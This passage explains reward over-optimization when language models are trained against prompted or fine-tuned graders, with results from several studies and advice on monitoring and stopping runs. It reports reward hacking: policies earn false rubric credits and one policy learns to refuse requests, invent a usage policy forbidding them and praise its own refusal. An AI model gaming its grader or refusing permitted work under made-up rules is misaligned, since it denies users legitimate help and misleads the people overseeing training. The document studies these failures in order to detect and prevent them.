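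*Correlated Proxies* also shows such correlations breaking down in practice. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. In a language model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. Training against the proxy without any restriction lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. With a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, the true reward rose to 16.9 instead, and with the more common Kullback–Leibler penalty it rose to 16.8.

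At the best of several strengths tested, these penalties prevented a large loss but produced only a small gain. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, a Kullback–Leibler penalty helped no more than stopping training early. A developer who can check the policy regularly may therefore not need a penalty.

### Rewriting the prompt during a run

Realignment means updating the grader with fresh expert feedback on the current policy's outputs. Ye and Benton tested this for prompted graders after 350 steps of training on stories. They collected new critiques, used them to write new rubrics and few-shot prompts, and measured agreement on the new stories. Agreement was generally lower than it had been for the same kinds of prompts at step 0.

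Some of this shortfall may have arisen because training made the stories more alike in the qualities that both graders recognize. That would lower the correlation even for an equally good rubric, as in the coherence example. But the training results were also disappointing. Ye and Benton realigned their story rubrics four times, using about 3,000 expert gradings by the end of the run, and performance did not increase substantially after the first realignment. Three rounds of realignment with research plans went no better. They interpret this to mean that a grader's judgement becomes harder to adjust through its prompt once the policy has optimized against that grader.

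Gao and colleagues had calculated what realignment should achieve if every new proxy were as good as the last. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward is

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

With the earlier values, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy that moves 2.7 units against a single proxy gains about 1.4. Using four proxies in turn, it would gain 3.2 over the same distance. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but the rubric runs suggest that they get worse for prompted graders.

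Few-shot prompts did no better when the same prompt was used for all topics. With separate examples for each topic, realignment raised agreement on stories in every round. These runs recovered around 35 percent of the gap but used about 5,000 expert gradings.

### Fine-tuned graders

Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its prompt. Ye and Benton trained the grader, a small model, to reproduce the expert's complete gradings, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. Every few hundred steps, they collected new expert gradings of the current policy's responses and trained the grader further.

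The method needs a large first batch of samples. Training the grader on only a few samples made agreement worse than with the plain prompt, and the grader became clearly better only after training on thousands. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

For stories, Ye and Benton report these results:

| What the grader learned from | Expert gradings at the start | Added in each later round | Result |
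|---|---|---|---|
| Complete gradings | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% of the gap recovered |
| Complete gradings | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Complete gradings | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Its own gradings, written with the expert's critique at hand | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Scores only | 20,000 | 10,000 | over-optimization within 200 steps in every round |

The version that used the most expert samples needed about a third as many as training directly on expert scores, and the version that used the fewest needed up to twenty times fewer. For research plans, 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps were enough to close the whole gap. But with human experts, the first 3,000 gradings alone would still take 1,600 hours and cost $75,000 at the rates for reviewing research ideas.

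In the fourth row, the small model was given the expert's critique of a story and then graded the story. Ye and Benton discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and trained the grader on the rest. This worked equally well when the expert's feedback included only written comments and no scores. So a novelist who can explain what is wrong with a story but dislikes scoring it could still provide all the feedback needed to train the grader.

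The last row is the most striking because the scores-only grader learned from far more stories than the graders that recovered 80 percent. Each update brought its agreement on the current policy's stories back up, but agreement fell again within a few hundred steps, and the expert reward fell with it. A developer who checked agreement only right after each update would have missed these declines.

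The scores-only grader predicts a number directly from the story, while the others write a critique first. Writing a critique might itself make a grader more robust, regardless of where it learned to do so, so the written feedback may not be what made the difference.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model as the expert and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed with the expert to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of responses. However, policies trained against judges that scored at once soon showed over-optimization, while policies trained against reasoning judges reached high expert scores.

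However, the reasoning judges needed to learn from the expert's own reasoning, and those trained without it were less effective. Giving the other judges rubrics written by the expert did not solve their problems. Both explanations for Ye and Benton's result therefore seem to be partly right: a grader benefits from reasoning before it gives a verdict, and it learns to do this better from the expert's reasoning than from scores.

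Liu and colleagues then read what the successful policies had written. One had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. The model that served as the expert gave these responses high scores, and so did a different model that judged a public benchmark. Agreement between grader and expert can't reveal this kind of problem, because both score the response highly. Ye and Benton saw a milder version when they trained directly on expert scores. They stopped the runs manually because, beyond a certain point, the policy's outputs became nearly the same. Someone should therefore read a few dozen responses at every check, even if the scores look good.

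### Graders that start equal and end apart

Ye and Benton also took the graders from three successive rounds of fine-tuning on complete gradings and trained a new policy from scratch against each. Near the starting policy, all three agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, graders from the later rounds consistently agreed better with the expert. Only training against the second or third grader recovered the whole gap.

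Choosing a grader by its initial agreement is a problem, because here that agreement was nearly the same for graders that produced clearly different policies. The first-round grader was trained only on responses from the untrained policy. The later graders were also trained on responses from partly trained policies and had presumably learned to recognize the faults in those responses.

The later graders had also learned from more expert gradings, so the kind of data may not be the only cause. But if volume were the main reason, they should have had an advantage at the start of training too. Theory also gives little reason to expect much from volume alone. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence a policy can safely use grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Their analysis assumes the comparisons were chosen in advance, without looking at which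 responses are good, so it doesn't cover feedback on what the policy writes later in training. The results from successive rounds suggest this later feedback is especially valuable.

### A weak grader and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how the grader affects the growth of errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with GRPO. Within each subject, they changed only the model that applied the rubrics. The panel of three leading models mentioned earlier checked the grader's verdicts at regular intervals.

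The researchers measured exploitation as the share of newly met criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. A criterion was newly met if the grader had started marking it as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts matching the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| The same, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
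| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| The same, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker grader, the proxy reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The policy trained on medical questions with the weaker grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. In this case, initial agreement did predict which grader would stay reliable during training.

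The percentages could rise even if the policy didn't become better at fooling the grader. Once the policy has learned what it can, few deserved credits are left to earn, so false ones make up a larger share of the new credits. Either way, the policy gains little from further training. The researchers trained only one policy per setting, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weaker grader in medicine.

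Even training with the stronger grader made the policy worse in important ways. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers from the trained and untrained policies, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9 percent for avoiding errors or other faults.

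The grader and the panel could agree almost perfectly on these rubrics and still miss the decline, because the rubrics hardly cover what got worse. Experts who check a policy during training should therefore judge whole responses without looking at the grader's rubric.

### Checking and stopping

In Ye and Benton's schedule, the expert scores 100 stories every 50 steps, only about 3 percent as many as the policy writes. Each check would take human reviewers about 53 hours if they scored stories as quickly as research ideas. Checking less often would save money, but Ye and Benton found that over-optimization is hard to reverse. A developer should therefore save a copy of the policy at each check and return to an earlier copy if the expert reward falls.

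Ye and Benton's stopping rule is triggered by a fall of one standard deviation, so its behavior depends heavily on which standard deviation this means. Suppose the expert's scores for single stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the threshold is a 10-point fall between two checks, the policy can lose 3 points at every check without ever triggering the rule. If the threshold is instead the standard error of the average, which is 1 point for 100 stories, the rule will stop an unchanged policy about 24 percent of the time, because both averages are noisy.

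A developer can reduce both risks by using the lower threshold as an alarm and having the expert score another 200 stories before deciding. It also helps to use the same topics at every check, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison, and to compare the result with several earlier checks.

The check can also measure agreement if the 100 responses come in groups, for example eight stories on each of twelve topics. The correlation would have a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 but not from 0.5 to 0.4. If the expert reward is still rising, low agreement is not a reason to stop, since the policy may just have made most of the gains it can get from this grader. But it does mean that further training against this grader will probably bring little, so it is a good time to realign. If the expert reward is falling, the developer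 should stop whatever the correlation is.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that can be used between checks without an expert, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how probable those responses are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end.

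That study had only four runs. Each prompt also had its own rubric, so the signal may work less well with one rubric for all stories. It also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. But it is easy enough to compute often, and a developer could use it to decide when to pay for an expert check.

Fine-tuned graders needed less supervision. Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals, between 250 and 800 steps depending on the setting, and any reasonable interval gave similar results. For prompted graders, one realignment seems worth trying. If the new rubrics don't agree with the expert on the current policy's responses, a second attempt will probably fail too, and the expert's time is better spent writing critiques for fine-tuning.

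### Testing candidates on later outputs

Comparing the graders from successive rounds suggests a better test for the original choice among twenty rubrics, although Ye and Benton don't propose it. A developer can measure each rubric's agreement on responses from a partly trained policy as well as on those from the starting policy. Suppose one rubric has a correlation of 0.55 on the early stories and 0.20 on the later ones, and another has 0.50 and 0.40. A developer who tested only the early stories would pick the first, but the second is more likely to remain useful after a few hundred steps.

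To get the later stories, the developer has to train a policy against a reward model. Using one of the twenty rubrics would bias the comparison against that rubric, because the policy would have learned to exploit its particular faults. The plain prompt is a better choice because it is not one of the candidates. It uses the same small model as the rubrics, so a policy trained against it will probably exploit weaknesses that many of them share.

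The test doesn't take more of the expert's time if the expert scores eight early and eight late stories on each of 50 topics, instead of sixteen early ones. In the earlier example with a true correlation of 0.4, this raises the standard error of each measurement from about 0.04 to about 0.05. The test requires one additional training run of a few hundred steps, but the number of gradings for each rubric stays the same.

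Nobody seems to have tried this with rubrics. The evidence for it comes from fine-tuned graders that were trained on different data. Twenty rubrics written from the same early critiques may all fail on later stories in the same way. If they do, the developer at least finds out before the main run and can have the expert critique some of the later stories before writing new rubrics.
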